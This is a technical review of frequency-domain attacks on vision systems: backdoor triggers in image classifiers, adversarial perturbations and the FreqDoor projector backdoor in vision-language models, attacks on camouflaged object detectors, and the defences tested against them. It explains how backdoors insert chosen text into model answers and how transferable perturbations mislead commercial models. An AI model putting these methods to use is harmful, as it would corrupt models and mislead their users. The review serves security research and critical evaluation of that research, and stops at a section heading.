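A weighted sum such as LFBA's objective requires the attacker to decide in advance how much weight to give invisibility. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues) keeps the goals separate. Its evolutionary search scores every trigger on its backdoor error, the size of its change and the distance of its frequencies from zero. One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. For example, a trigger with an error of 0.2 and a size of 0.3 dominates one with an error of 0.25 and a size of 0.4 if their frequencies are equally low. It does not dominate one with an error of 0.1 and a size of 0.5, because that trigger has a lower error.

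In each round, LADDER exchanges parts between triggers, randomly alters them, and keeps the non-dominated ones. If there are too many or too few, it favors those closest to the attacker's target values. The search used a VGG surrogate model, and the resulting triggers also worked on ResNet victim models. Favoring low frequencies mainly helps the trigger survive image processing. After filtering, compression and brightness changes, the low-frequency triggers still worked 90.23% of the time on average, compared with 18.43% for middle-frequency triggers from the same search.

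### WPDA: two poisoned images

*WPDA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint of the same name in 2024, focuses on the poisoning rate. The attack uses wavelet packets, which divide frequencies more finely than the ordinary wavelet transform. At the second level, the ordinary transform splits only the coarse sub-band, giving seven sub-bands in total, while wavelet packets split all four first-level sub-bands, giving sixteen. WPDA identifies the most important of these sub-bands and puts the trigger there.

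Song and colleagues report that WPDA reaches a success rate of 98.12% with only two poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Hammoud and Ghanem's attack had almost no success with 50 poisoned images. WPDA's result is surprising because a network could memorise two wrongly labelled images without learning the trigger. The trigger must be easier to learn than the images themselves. The outcome could also depend heavily on which two images the attacker picks, so the spread over repeated attempts is as important as the best result.

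### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows published results on CIFAR-10. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image similarity, is 20 · log₁₀(255/d) decibels, where d is the root mean square change in grey levels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Success rate | Clean accuracy (without backdoor) | PSNR | Change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
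| Smooth trigger | 10% | 97.25% | 84.54% (85.50%) | – | – |
| FTrojan | 5% | 99.97% | 86.05% (87.12%) | 40.9 | 2.3 |
| FIBA | 5% | 97.60% | 91.13% (93.14%) | 29.7 | 8.4 |
| Sensitivity map | 1% | 99.44% | 94.38% (93.92%) | 43.2 | 1.8 |
| DUBA | – | 99.98% | 91.55% (91.91%) | 38.0 | 3.2 |
| LFBA | 5% | 99.88% | 92.91% (93.14%) | 44.3 | 1.6 |
| LADDER | 5% | 99.99% | 92.82% (93.14%) | 44.8 | 1.5 |
| WPDA | 0.004% | 98.12% | – | – | – |

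Liu and colleagues measured the FIBA figures. The PSNR for the sensitivity-map attack comes from a different network, VGG19, for which the map selects different frequencies. The main text of the DUBA paper gives no poisoning rate.

The papers use different networks, so clean accuracies are comparable only within a row. Even within a row, small differences probably mean little. Hammoud and Ghanem's model became 0.46 points more accurate after poisoning, presumably by chance, and several of the reported losses are no larger.

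### Why a network can learn such a faint trigger

A change of two grey levels is too small to identify in a single pixel, because pixels vary far more than that between photographs. A frequency coefficient combines the changes of all the pixels. In a 32×32 greyscale image, adding a single wave with a root mean square strength of 2 levels changes the wave's orthonormal DCT coefficient by 2 · √1024 = 64, compared with 16 for a wave of the same strength in the first section's 8×8 block. If the coefficient in the 32×32 image is usually within 10 of zero in clean images, a simple threshold separates images with the trigger from those without it.

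A CNN can do something similar to a DCT, although it does not normally calculate one. Its early filters respond weakly to the trigger's wave pattern at many positions, and later layers combine these responses. Random variation partly cancels out, while the trigger contributes at every position. The rule is also simple to learn, because the output for "truck" only has to rise with the strength of one pattern. The work on spectral bias found that networks tend to learn such smooth functions early.

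The network learns the trigger because the poisoned images are mislabelled. They may show birds, ships and dogs, but they all share the trigger and the label "truck". Their ordinary contents point to other labels, so the trigger is the most useful feature for reducing the error on them. Every poisoned image pushes the network's weights towards relying on the trigger, whereas memorising thousands of exceptions would require a separate adjustment for each.

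This explanation works less well for low frequencies, where clean photographs vary a lot and a small change is harder to distinguish. LADDER may avoid the problem by choosing frequencies separately for red, green and blue. The three channels of a photograph mostly rise and fall together, so a change in only one of them can stand out even if it is small compared with the variation in brightness.

The permitted change can still be too small for the attack to work reliably. When Qiao and colleagues reduced it to a fiftieth of their normal setting, LFBA's success rate on traffic signs fell below 20%. At a less extreme setting, altering four coefficients instead of one raised the success rate from 77% to 92.8%.

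### Small images and uneven baselines

Most of this evidence comes from small images. CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs are 32×32 pixels in these experiments, and the largest images in the LFBA and LADDER tests are 64×64. FTrojan's ImageNet test uses 224×224 photographs but only 16 classes and 20,567 training images, and DUBA's uses 100 classes. Both attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time, so larger images alone do not seem to stop a backdoor.

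A poisoning rate that works on one dataset may not work on another. Hammoud and Ghanem's attack had a success rate of only 0.17% on ImageNet when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, which is about 6,400 images if they used the full training set of about 1.28 million. On CIFAR-10, 100 poisoned images were enough for a 72% success rate. A larger change to the images might have helped on ImageNet, but success at a tiny poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a similar rate would work on a large collection of photographs.

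The comparisons between attacks are also uneven. Gao and colleagues discuss FTrojan as a frequency attack but leave it out of DUBA's comparison tables. When Liu and colleagues measured both attacks on CIFAR-10, FTrojan had a PSNR of 41.16 and DUBA had 29.35, far below the 37.98 that Gao and colleagues report for DUBA. The two DUBA figures correspond to typical pixel changes of about 9 and 3 grey levels, respectively. The two groups may have used different trigger images or strengths, but the choice affects whether DUBA appears stealthier than FIBA.

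FIBA's results vary even more. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 is 68.83% in the LFBA paper and 97.60% in the LADDER paper. The two papers share several authors and list the same clean accuracy of 91.13%, so one of the success rates may be a copying error. Gao and colleagues report 99.26%. Hammoud and Ghanem obtained 95.06%, but with a PSNR of 19.40, which corresponds to a clearly visible change of about 27 grey levels.

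LADDER's comparison also appears to reuse a result from a different network. For traffic signs, Liu and colleagues list FTrojan with a clean accuracy of 96.63% and a success rate of 99.25%. Both figures match those in the original FTrojan paper, which used a smaller network whose accuracy without a backdoor was 97.20%. Liu and colleagues subtract FTrojan's accuracy from their own network's 98.55% and get a loss of 1.92 points, while the loss in the original paper was 0.57 points.

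The newer attacks have almost no room to improve on FTrojan's success rate. In Hammoud and Ghanem's own comparison, with 3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, FTrojan succeeded 99.99% of the time and their sensitivity-map attack 99.43%. Later attacks are mainly designed to use fainter triggers, resist image processing and work at lower poisoning rates. A fair test would tune every attack to the same image change and poisoning rate on the same network, and none of these papers does that for all the attacks in the table.

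## Do these attacks work on vision-language models?

Frequency-domain attacks work on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. But "success" in the published studies can mean anything from a slightly different caption to a description the attacker chose. Success rates are highest when the attacker trains part of the model.

### From image to tokens

A VLM usually has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder, often a vision transformer, computes a list of numbers, called features, for each patch of the image and another for the whole image. The projector, a much smaller network, converts these features into the kind of tokens the language model uses for words. The language model processes these tokens together with the user's question and produces an answer.

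The language model receives only the encoder's features, not the pixels, and the encoder is the same kind of network as an image classifier. Many encoders belong to the CLIP family, and are trained to give matching images and captions similar features. A small change to the pixels can shift these features, just as it can change a classifier's label. If the features of a cat photograph come to resemble those of a fire hydrant, the language model will tend to describe a fire hydrant. An attacker can compute such a change on a public encoder without access to the target's language model.

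### Altered captions and judgements of realism

*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on five open Qwen and BLIP-2 models, using five datasets of real photographs and five of generated images. The attacker sees only the model's text output. The attack adds random noise to one band of Fourier coefficients, submits several versions of the image, keeps the one that moves the output furthest in the desired direction, and repeats this for up to five rounds.

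In the first task, the model rated how real an image looked on a scale from 0 to 10, and the attack used high frequencies to push the rating in the wrong direction. The table shows the share of images rated above 5.

| Model | Images | Judged real before | Judged real after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Generated fantasy scenes | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Generated outdoor scenes | 95.9% | 99.2% |
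| Qwen2-VL-7B | COCO photographs | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CIFAR-10 photographs | 89.0% | 71.5% |
| BLIP2-6.7B | COCO photographs | 77% | 58% |
| BLIP2-6.7B | Flickr30k photographs | 78% | 23% |

Most of the changes for Qwen2-VL-7B are small, and the model was already wrong about nearly all the generated outdoor scenes. The exception is BLIP2-6.7B, whose average rating of Flickr30k photographs fell from 5.75 to 1.73, although that average had started close to the boundary.

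The second task was captioning, with noise in a narrow band of middle frequencies. The attack aimed for a drift of 0.5, where drift is one minus the similarity between the CLIP features of the old and new captions. Average drift was between 0.01 and 0.26 for every model and dataset. Vice and colleagues describe the new captions as less detailed, but this is true only of some models. On COCO, captions from Qwen2-VL-7B became about six tokens shorter on average, while those from the 2B version became two tokens longer.

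Much of the effect seems to have little to do with the choice of band. Noise selected to lower the realism rating of real photographs lowered it by 0.62 points, while noise in the other band, selected to change captions, lowered it by 0.37. The caption attack caused an average caption drift of 0.168 on real photographs, and the realism attack caused 0.133. Choosing the best of many attempts also produces some change on its own. If a model's rating varies by a point whenever the image changes slightly, at least one of twenty noisy versions will almost certainly get a lower rating. A comparison with randomly chosen noise, or with an ordinary JPEG copy, would show how much the selection adds.

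Vice and colleagues conclude that VLMs judge images by low-level structure more than by meaning. This is less of a flaw when the task is to judge whether an image is real, because image generators leave traces in the high frequencies, and a generated image of an ordinary street has no other obvious sign of being fake.

### Medical images and varying questions

A perturbation that misleads a VLM on one question may fail when the user asks another. *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for medical models that answer questions about images. Its attack optimises the perturbation in the frequency domain while adjusting a piece of text to counteract it, so the perturbation has to work with many wordings.

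SPARTA succeeded 67% of the time on average across three models and four datasets, compared with 62% for the baseline. Success presumably means that the model gave a wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question, the wrong answer is always the opposite one, but for an open question it may be any other word, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well an attacker could make the model give a chosen diagnosis. The 5-point improvement is also modest, and the changing text could account for some or all of it.

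*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reports that black-box attacks with a low-frequency component are feasible if the attacker can submit images and see the model's scores for possible next tokens. This is more access than Vice and colleagues assume, and many services return only text.

### FRA-Attack: a description of the attacker's choice

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRA-Attack, which has the harder goal of making the target model describe one image as if it were a second image chosen by the attacker. The attacker computes the perturbation on three public CLIP encoders and relies on it to transfer to the target model.

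FRA-Attack uses frequency in two places. The first is the loss, which applies the DCT to the sequence of patch features and compares the high-frequency part with that of the chosen image. Suppose one feature has the values 1, 1, 5, 1 in four patches. Adding 3 to all of them changes only the zero-frequency coefficient, so it does not change this loss. The loss therefore depends on differences between patches, and a separate term compares the features of the whole images. "High-frequency" is a loose description, because the cutoff excludes only a small share of the components and the attack then uses the strongest of the rest. The DCT also treats the patches as one long line, with the end of each row next to the start of the following one.

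Second, the attack weakens the high frequencies of the pixel gradient before each step. Yuan and colleagues argue that these frequencies contain most of what is specific to the surrogate models. The two choices are compatible because the first concerns differences between patch features and the second concerns patterns of pixels.

The 15 targets are 12 models and the "thinking" modes of three of them, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Each target described the altered image and the chosen image, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.5, which GPT-4o's instructions define as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. The table also gives FRA-Attack's results with stricter thresholds.

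| Target model | Best earlier attack, above 0.5 | FRA-Attack, above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 47.5% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 77.9% | 87.1% | 74.9% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 52.3% | 57.3% | 38.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 9.5% |

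The attack therefore often makes a model mention the chosen image's main subject, but rarely produces a nearly identical description. A check that did not depend on GPT-4o's similarity scores gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned at least one of the image's main subjects in 92% of cases and all of them in 28%. Gemma's results are harder to interpret. Four older attacks that almost always failed on the other models succeeded 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma, so some of the apparent successes on Gemma are probably chance similarities. One of these older attacks is a version of the spectrum simulation attack, which transferred well between classifiers but succeeded at most 1% of the time on every model except Gemma.

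Turning on thinking made little difference. The success rate was 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, each within 3 points of the rate in ordinary mode. This would make sense if the encoder had already passed on the wrong content, since more reasoning cannot recover an object that is missing from the tokens.

### How much frequency adds to FRA-Attack

Removing the gradient smoothing lowered FRA-Attack's success rate by 5.5 points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it by 2.3 on Gemini-3-flash. Removing the loss on patch frequencies lowered it by 2.7 to 5.8 points. Results varied by 2 to 3 points between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The smoothing strength also needs careful tuning. On six models, the chosen strength raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 69.0%, but much weaker and much stronger smoothing both did worse than none.

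The number of surrogates mattered far more. With one CLIP encoder instead of three, the success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini-3-flash. The comparison with the best earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, may understate what that attack can do, because Yuan and colleagues switched off the step that collects extra images similar to the chosen one. Without that step, both attacks have the same information.

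All these results use a budget of 16 grey levels. The average success rate across the same three commercial models was 60.0% at that budget, 28.3% at 8 levels and 4.0% at 4. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for an image that looks the same as the original, but Sharma and colleagues had found low-frequency perturbations visible at 16 levels.

The perturbations still depend on fine detail, despite the smoothed gradients. In tests with 100 image pairs, a very slight blur cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4. This blur weakens stripes that repeat every eight pixels by about 6%, and the finest stripes by 43%. The perturbations probably depend on fine detail partly because the attack keeps only the sign of the accumulated gradient, which brings back some high frequencies. JPEG compression at quality 75 had almost no effect.

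The experiments cover descriptions of ordinary photographs. Yuan and colleagues did not test questions about an image or longer conversations. They say the method is not designed for line drawings or screenshots with a lot of text.

### FreqDoor: a backdoor in the projector

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) plants a backdoor in a VLM during training. Like FIBA, it mixes some of a trigger image's Fourier amplitudes into the victim's image. The user's question contains no trigger.

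The attacker needs white-box access and control over training, as a dishonest model supplier or fine-tuning service would have. They train only the projector and leave the encoder and language model unchanged. They poison 40% of the training pairs, compared with 10% or less in the classifier attacks above. That rate would be hard to hide in someone else's dataset, but an attacker who does the training doesn't need to hide it.

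Each poisoned answer is an otherwise normal response with a text chosen in advance inserted into it. Training teaches the model to give ordinary answers to clean images and poisoned answers to images with the trigger, and an extra term keeps the predicted words close in meaning to the correct ones. An attack succeeds if the chosen text appears, even if the rest of the answer describes the image correctly. The attacker can therefore insert one prepared message but, unlike with FRA-Attack, can't choose a new description for each image.

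| Model | Flickr8k captions | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions | OK-VQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

The frequency trigger does not succeed more often than a visible patch. In the same comparison, BadNets, which uses such a patch, reached success rates of 99.9% on Flickr8k and 99.2% on COCO with BLIP-2. The reason to use FreqDoor is concealment, although its trigger is not especially faint. At the standard strength, the PSNR is about 27.7 decibels, a typical change of 10 grey levels, while several classifier backdoors change the image by about 2 grey levels. A version of FreqDoor with roughly half the standard change activated the BLIP-2 backdoor only 24.4% of the time.

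The backdoors rely mostly on the trigger's low frequencies. When Prodhan and colleagues applied only the low-frequency part to new images, the backdoors worked 50% to 56% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the middle- and high-frequency parts. They did not retrain the models for this test, so it shows which part of the existing trigger the models had learned. A backdoor trained on high frequencies from the start might still work.

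### The defences tested against FreqDoor

Prodhan and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring and three backdoor detectors against the attack. On Flickr8k, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate to 64.0% for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP and to 53.2% for LLaVA. Blurring reduced it to 61.5% for BLIP-2 and 75.9% for InstructBLIP, but to 8.5% for LLaVA.

The detectors' results also depended on the model. STRIP overlays other images on the input and checks whether the answer stays unusually stable. It detected 60.0% of triggered images for BLIP-2 and 50.6% for InstructBLIP while flagging about 5% of clean ones. It did not work for LLaVA, where it flagged more clean images than triggered ones. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations inside the network, detected 57.6% for BLIP-2, 21.6% for InstructBLIP and 5.0% for LLaVA.

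Spectral Signatures caught 12.2% at best. Despite its name, it looks for outliers in the network's internal features, not in image frequencies. None of the three detectors examines the image's spectrum, where the trigger is, so it is unknown whether FreqDoor would evade a detector like that of Zeng and colleagues.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Prodhan and colleagues report that Beatrix, tested on BLIP-2, has an AUROC of 0.990 but catches only 57.6% of triggered images at a 5% false alarm rate. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, and a detector with that catch rate can have an AUROC of at most 0.979. BLIP-2's scores on BLEU, a standard measure of caption quality, also differ between the text and the table. The tables compare clean and triggered inputs in the backdoored models but leave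 out the original models, so they do not show how much the backdoor reduces performance on clean inputs.

### Replication

No independent replication of SPARTA, FRA-Attack, FreqDoor or Vice and colleagues' attack seems to have appeared by October 2026. FreqDoor is only a month old. Yuan and colleagues promise to release FRA-Attack's code once their paper is accepted, and Vice and colleagues have published their altered images, which others could test on newer models.

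Yuan and colleagues' tests of earlier attacks show that a success rate measured on one generation of models is a poor guide to the next. The title of the 2025 paper on M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2, claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, M-Attack succeeded 23.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 49.2% on Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in the surrogates and test images may explain some of the gap.

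## How do camouflaged object detectors hold up under image corruption and attack?

Camouflaged object detectors lose much of their accuracy when blur or noise hides fine detail, and a small adversarial perturbation can make their masks useless. No published study seems to have tested whether a frequency branch makes them easier or harder to attack.

### Blur, noise and weather

*COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) applies eight kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to the 2,026 test images of COD10K. It tests three published pixel-based detectors without retraining them, along with Sayem's own small detector, RobustCODLite, which has a frequency branch. The table gives Dice scores, F-measures that weight precision and recall equally. Each corruption score is an average over the five severities.

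| Detector | Clean | Fog | Reduced contrast | JPEG | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Motion blur | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.636 | 0.566 | 0.580 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.661 | 0.624 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.646 | 0.611 | 0.477 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.573 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.663 | 0.626 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.632 |

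Motion blur lowers SINet-v2's Dice score by 18.5 points (hundredths), while fog lowers it by less than half a point. Sayem calls blur and noise "geometric" corruptions and the rest "photometric", but two of the photometric ones, JPEG compression and rain, each lower the score by about 10 points. Grouping the corruptions by their effect on different frequencies fits these results better. Blur and JPEG compression remove fine detail, and noise and rain obscure it. Fog and lower contrast weaken fine and coarse patterns alike, so the texture's pattern remains.

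RobustCODLite keeps 92.3% of its score on clean images on average, compared with 87.7% for SINet-v2, 84.8% for ZoomNet and 84.1% for PFNet. Its frequency branch subtracts the average of the surrounding 5×5 square from each pixel, takes the absolute value, and averages over the three colour channels. The network merges the resulting map of fine detail with its other features just before it produces the mask.

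But RobustCODLite also trained on the same eight kinds of corruption that the benchmark uses, and this training matters more than the branch. The model keeps 90.2% of its clean score without the branch, but only 86.5% without the corrupted training images, which is less than SINet-v2 keeps. A version without either, and without an extra loss that rewards consistent predictions, keeps 84.7%.

The branch therefore raises the Dice score on corrupted images by about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. This gain is uncertain because Sayem trained each version only once and did not test a branch of the same size with a different input. The reported breakdown is also inconsistent with the average. Sayem writes that the branch helps most on blur, by 1.8 points for Gaussian blur and 2.1 for motion blur, and has little effect on photometric corruptions. But for the average gain to be 1.8 points, the other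 six corruptions would have to gain about 1.75 points each.

A map of fine detail is unlikely to help most when blur has removed that detail. A sharp vertical edge between brightnesses of 40 and 60 produces values of up to 8 in the map, but after a five-pixel horizontal blur the maximum is 2.4. The benchmark's motion blur is always horizontal, so it preserves changes from top to bottom, and the branch may still detect part of an outline from them. Subtracting the local average leaves 96% of the energy of random pixel noise, so noise passes into the map almost unchanged.

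### Frequency-based detectors in haze and low light

The published detectors tested on COD10K-C do not use frequency transforms. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Unfolding Network for Real-World Concealed Object Segmentation*, tested two detectors that do, FEDER and FSEL, on artificially degraded images. They retrained both, along with the *RUN* (2025) detector, which repeatedly re-estimates the object and the background and does not rely on a frequency transform. The table gives F-measures on COD10K, all with a ResNet-50 backbone.

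| Detector | Clean | Low light | Haze | Low light, haze and low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDER | 0.715 | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.322 |
| FSEL | 0.722 | 0.213 | 0.467 | 0.317 |
| RUN | 0.747 | 0.539 | 0.528 | 0.345 |

FEDER and RUN keep similar shares of their clean scores, 71% to 73% in low light or haze and about 45% when low light, haze and low resolution occur together. FSEL's score appears to drop sharply in low light, but it is higher when haze and low resolution are added. Extra corruption is unlikely to help a detector, so FSEL's retraining for low light may have failed.

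RUN also included a built-in image restoration network. When He and colleagues instead built each of the three detectors into their own restoration system, the scores on the hardest images rose to 0.416 for FEDER, 0.435 for FSEL and 0.432 for RUN. Restoration raised scores by about 0.1, while using frequency information gave no consistent advantage or disadvantage. *Beyond Restoration* (2026) takes another approach, estimating how reliable each part of a degraded image is and adjusting the segmentation accordingly.

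### Gradient attacks on the mask

A calculated perturbation does far more damage than random noise. At the strongest noise level in COD10K-C, a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, SINet-v2 still has a Dice score of 0.466. In *ATTACK-COSM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reduced the weighted F-measure of its predecessor, SINet, from 0.617 to 0.145 with changes of at most 8 grey levels.

The attack adapts the usual classifier attack to masks by changing the image to increase the total error over all pixels. The researchers tried a single step of 8 grey levels (FGSM) and 40 steps of 2 grey levels each (PGD). They then tested the same altered images on six other detectors to simulate an attacker without access to those models. The table gives weighted F-measures on COD10K.

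| Detector | Backbone | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet (attacked directly) | ResNet-50 | 0.617 | 0.522 | 0.145 |
| PFNet | ResNet-50 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.216 |
| JCSOD | ResNet-50 | 0.716 | 0.604 | 0.221 |
| LSRNet | ResNet-50 | 0.690 | 0.534 | 0.198 |
| C2FNet | Res2Net-50 | 0.697 | 0.604 | 0.495 |
| BGNet | Res2Net-50 | 0.739 | 0.629 | 0.526 |
| POPNet | Res2Net-50 | 0.771 | 0.539 | 0.467 |

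The PGD perturbations transfer much better to detectors with SINet's backbone. Those detectors lose about 70% of their score, while detectors with Res2Net lose 29% to 39%. These backbones are publicly available, so an attacker who guesses the right one may need to know little else about the detector.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, found the same pattern with five backbones and the same budget of 8 grey levels. They trained the surrogate and the target detectors on different photographs. A momentum-based attack computed on a ResNet-50 surrogate lowered the structure-measure of a ResNet-50 detector from 0.792 to 0.496, but lowered the scores of three transformer-based detectors by only 0.035 to 0.058.

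Their own attack needs no segmentation model at all. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that they trained to produce photographs either from a mask or freely. The difference between the model's two outputs shows how to change a photograph so that it fits its true mask less well, which follows from Bayes' rule:

log p(mask | image) = log p(image, mask) − log p(image).

This attack lowered the structure-measure of all five detectors by 0.14 to 0.24. It was weaker than the best surrogate-based attacks when the surrogate and target shared a backbone, but more effective against most detectors when the backbones differed.

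### Adding, hiding and choosing objects

In ATTACK-COSM, Li and colleagues aim to reverse the mask, turning object into background and background into object. In practice, the attack mostly turned background into object. SINet's raw output is about 20 for object pixels and −5 for background pixels, and the threshold between them is zero, so background pixels need a smaller change to cross it.

The loss function probably makes this imbalance worse. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a pixel's raw output is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the correct value. That difference is about 0.007 for an output of −5 in the background but only 0.000000002 for an output of 20 on the object, so the attack has almost no gradient to follow on the object's pixels. A different loss function might hide objects more effectively, so the result is weak evidence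 that detectors resist attacks that hide objects.

To produce a chosen mask, the attackers replaced the error function with the squared distance between SINet's raw output and a target. They made SINet draw circles and squares at random positions, and output a batfish's mask for a tuna and vice versa. They report that this worked in most cases, but they give only examples and no success rate. Enlarging a mask only partly worked with fewer than 160 steps. All the attacks changed image files, so they do not show whether the same effect is possible in front of a camera.

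### Background texture and painted vehicles

In *Context-aware target texture perturbation attack for concealed object detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present CAT2P, an attack meant to hide objects from detectors. They worry that powerful detectors could reveal private body parts or military camouflage. CAT2P locates the object and uses the background's texture to generate a perturbation that disrupts the differences between them, in effect improving the camouflage in the image file.

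Zhang and colleagues report that CAT2P lowers detector performance by up to 40% while preserving image quality. PGD lowers SINet's weighted F-measure by 76%, but the two figures are hard to compare because CAT2P is described as a black-box attack, and hiding an object is a narrower goal than spoiling the mask in any way.

The term "adversarial camouflage" usually refers to a pattern on a physical object that makes an ordinary object detector miss it, rather than to an attack on a camouflaged object detector. For example, *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) optimised patterns for the surface of a 3D truck model in a game engine. The average precision of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, fell to 0.0099 out of 1. The truck does not have to resemble its background, and a person may see it easily. Such a pattern has to work from many angles, whereas CAT2P can calculate a new perturbation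 for each photograph.

### Does a frequency branch make a detector more exposed?

A detector that relies on faint differences in texture may be easy to fool because a small change can erase them. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a moth have brightnesses of 52 and 54, and two on the bark have 50 and 56. The averages are equal, so only the fine variation separates moth from bark. Lowering the moth's first pixel by 2 and raising its second by 2 makes the pairs identical. If the moth were instead 30 levels darker than the bark, an attacker limited to changing each pixel by 8 levels could alter both moth and bark and still leave a difference of 14. The attacker can also fake the texture cue by giving a patch of bark the moth's smoother texture.

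A frequency branch can amplify high-frequency perturbations. FDNet's filter, for example, can double them. But pixel-based detectors perform worse on blurred images, which shows that they also depend on fine detail, so removing the frequency branch would not remove this weakness.

A second representation could also make a detector harder to attack, because the attacker has to fool two branches, but it only helps if the changes that mislead one branch tend not to mislead the other. Both branches receive the same altered image, so the attacker does not have to divide the perturbation budget between them. With white-box access, the attacker can also calculate a gradient through the transform as easily as through any other layer.

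Many frequency-based detectors, including FEDER, FSEL and BASFNet, transform features from an ordinary backbone rather than the image itself, so a perturbation that corrupts those features also corrupts the input to the frequency modules. FDNet and CamoNAS transform the image directly, which gives them a better chance of resisting perturbations computed on a surrogate model that uses only pixels. Even so, FDNet's pixel branch uses the same kind of backbone as many other detectors.

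The nearest experimental evidence comes from other tasks, and it is mixed. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (Liao, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) studies CNN classifiers with a built-in DCT layer, and in some experiments of this kind DCT inputs made classifiers more robust. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* reports that a frequency-domain attack on three-dimensional medical scans has advantages over attacks on the scan values. Kim and colleagues found that transformers can be more vulnerable than CNNs to frequency-selective attacks, which matters here because many recent camouflage detectors have transformer backbones, with or without a frequency branch.

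One frequency-domain attack, SimBA, has been tested on camouflage detectors, although those detectors were pixel-based. SimBA searches for a perturbation among frequency patterns. In *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, it was the weakest of the attacks that query the target. It lowered the ResNet-50 detector's structure-measure from 0.792 to 0.706 after about 17,000 queries, while SignHunter, which works on pixels, lowered it to 0.227 with 10,000 queries.

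Li and colleagues suggest that SimBA fails because a camouflaged object and its background both lie at low frequencies, which makes it hard to find the right area to attack. This conflicts with the premise that fine texture distinguishes the object from its background. A simpler explanation is that SimBA tests too few patterns. It tests one at a time, and a 384×384 colour image has 442,368 of them, so its 10,000 steps can cover at most 2.3%. SignHunter, by contrast, changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount from the start. SimBA's failure is therefore weak evidence about which frequencies matter in camouflage.

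None of the seven detectors in ATTACK-COSM is frequency-based, and no published study seems to have set out to attack one that is. RobustCODLite would be a convenient test case because Sayem has trained it with and without its frequency branch. Researchers could attack both versions with full access to the gradients, then with perturbations generated on a pixel-only surrogate model, and compare how much of its original score each version retains.

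### Frequency triggers

No study seems to have planted a frequency-domain backdoor in a camouflaged object detector. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes growing work on backdoors in ordinary object detection, semantic segmentation and face recognition. FIBA has shown that a frequency trigger can work in medical segmentation, so there is no obvious technical barrier to attacking camouflaged object detectors the same way.

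The closest example in object detection is *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Its attack poisons the training images with a faint trigger, smoothed to avoid the high-frequency traces that Zeng and colleagues' detector picks up. After training, a different, visible trigger can activate the same backdoor, so finding one trigger does not reveal the other. The attack aims to make the object detector draw no boxes. In tests on YOLOv5 and YOLOv7, it reduced mean average precision by 70.0% and 84.5% in different settings.

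Copying this attack in a camouflage detector would require empty masks, which a simple check would find because all 4,040 images in the standard training set are meant to contain a camouflaged object. An attacker could avoid the check by moving or shrinking the masks instead. Poisoning 1% of the set would take about 40 images, but it is unknown whether a detector would learn a frequency trigger from so few.

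## How well do frequency-based defences work?

Frequency-based defences often stop attacks that were not designed to evade them, but most do much worse against adaptive attacks. The strongest published result under adaptive attack comes from a wavelet defence that also relies on adversarial training.

### Compression and filtering

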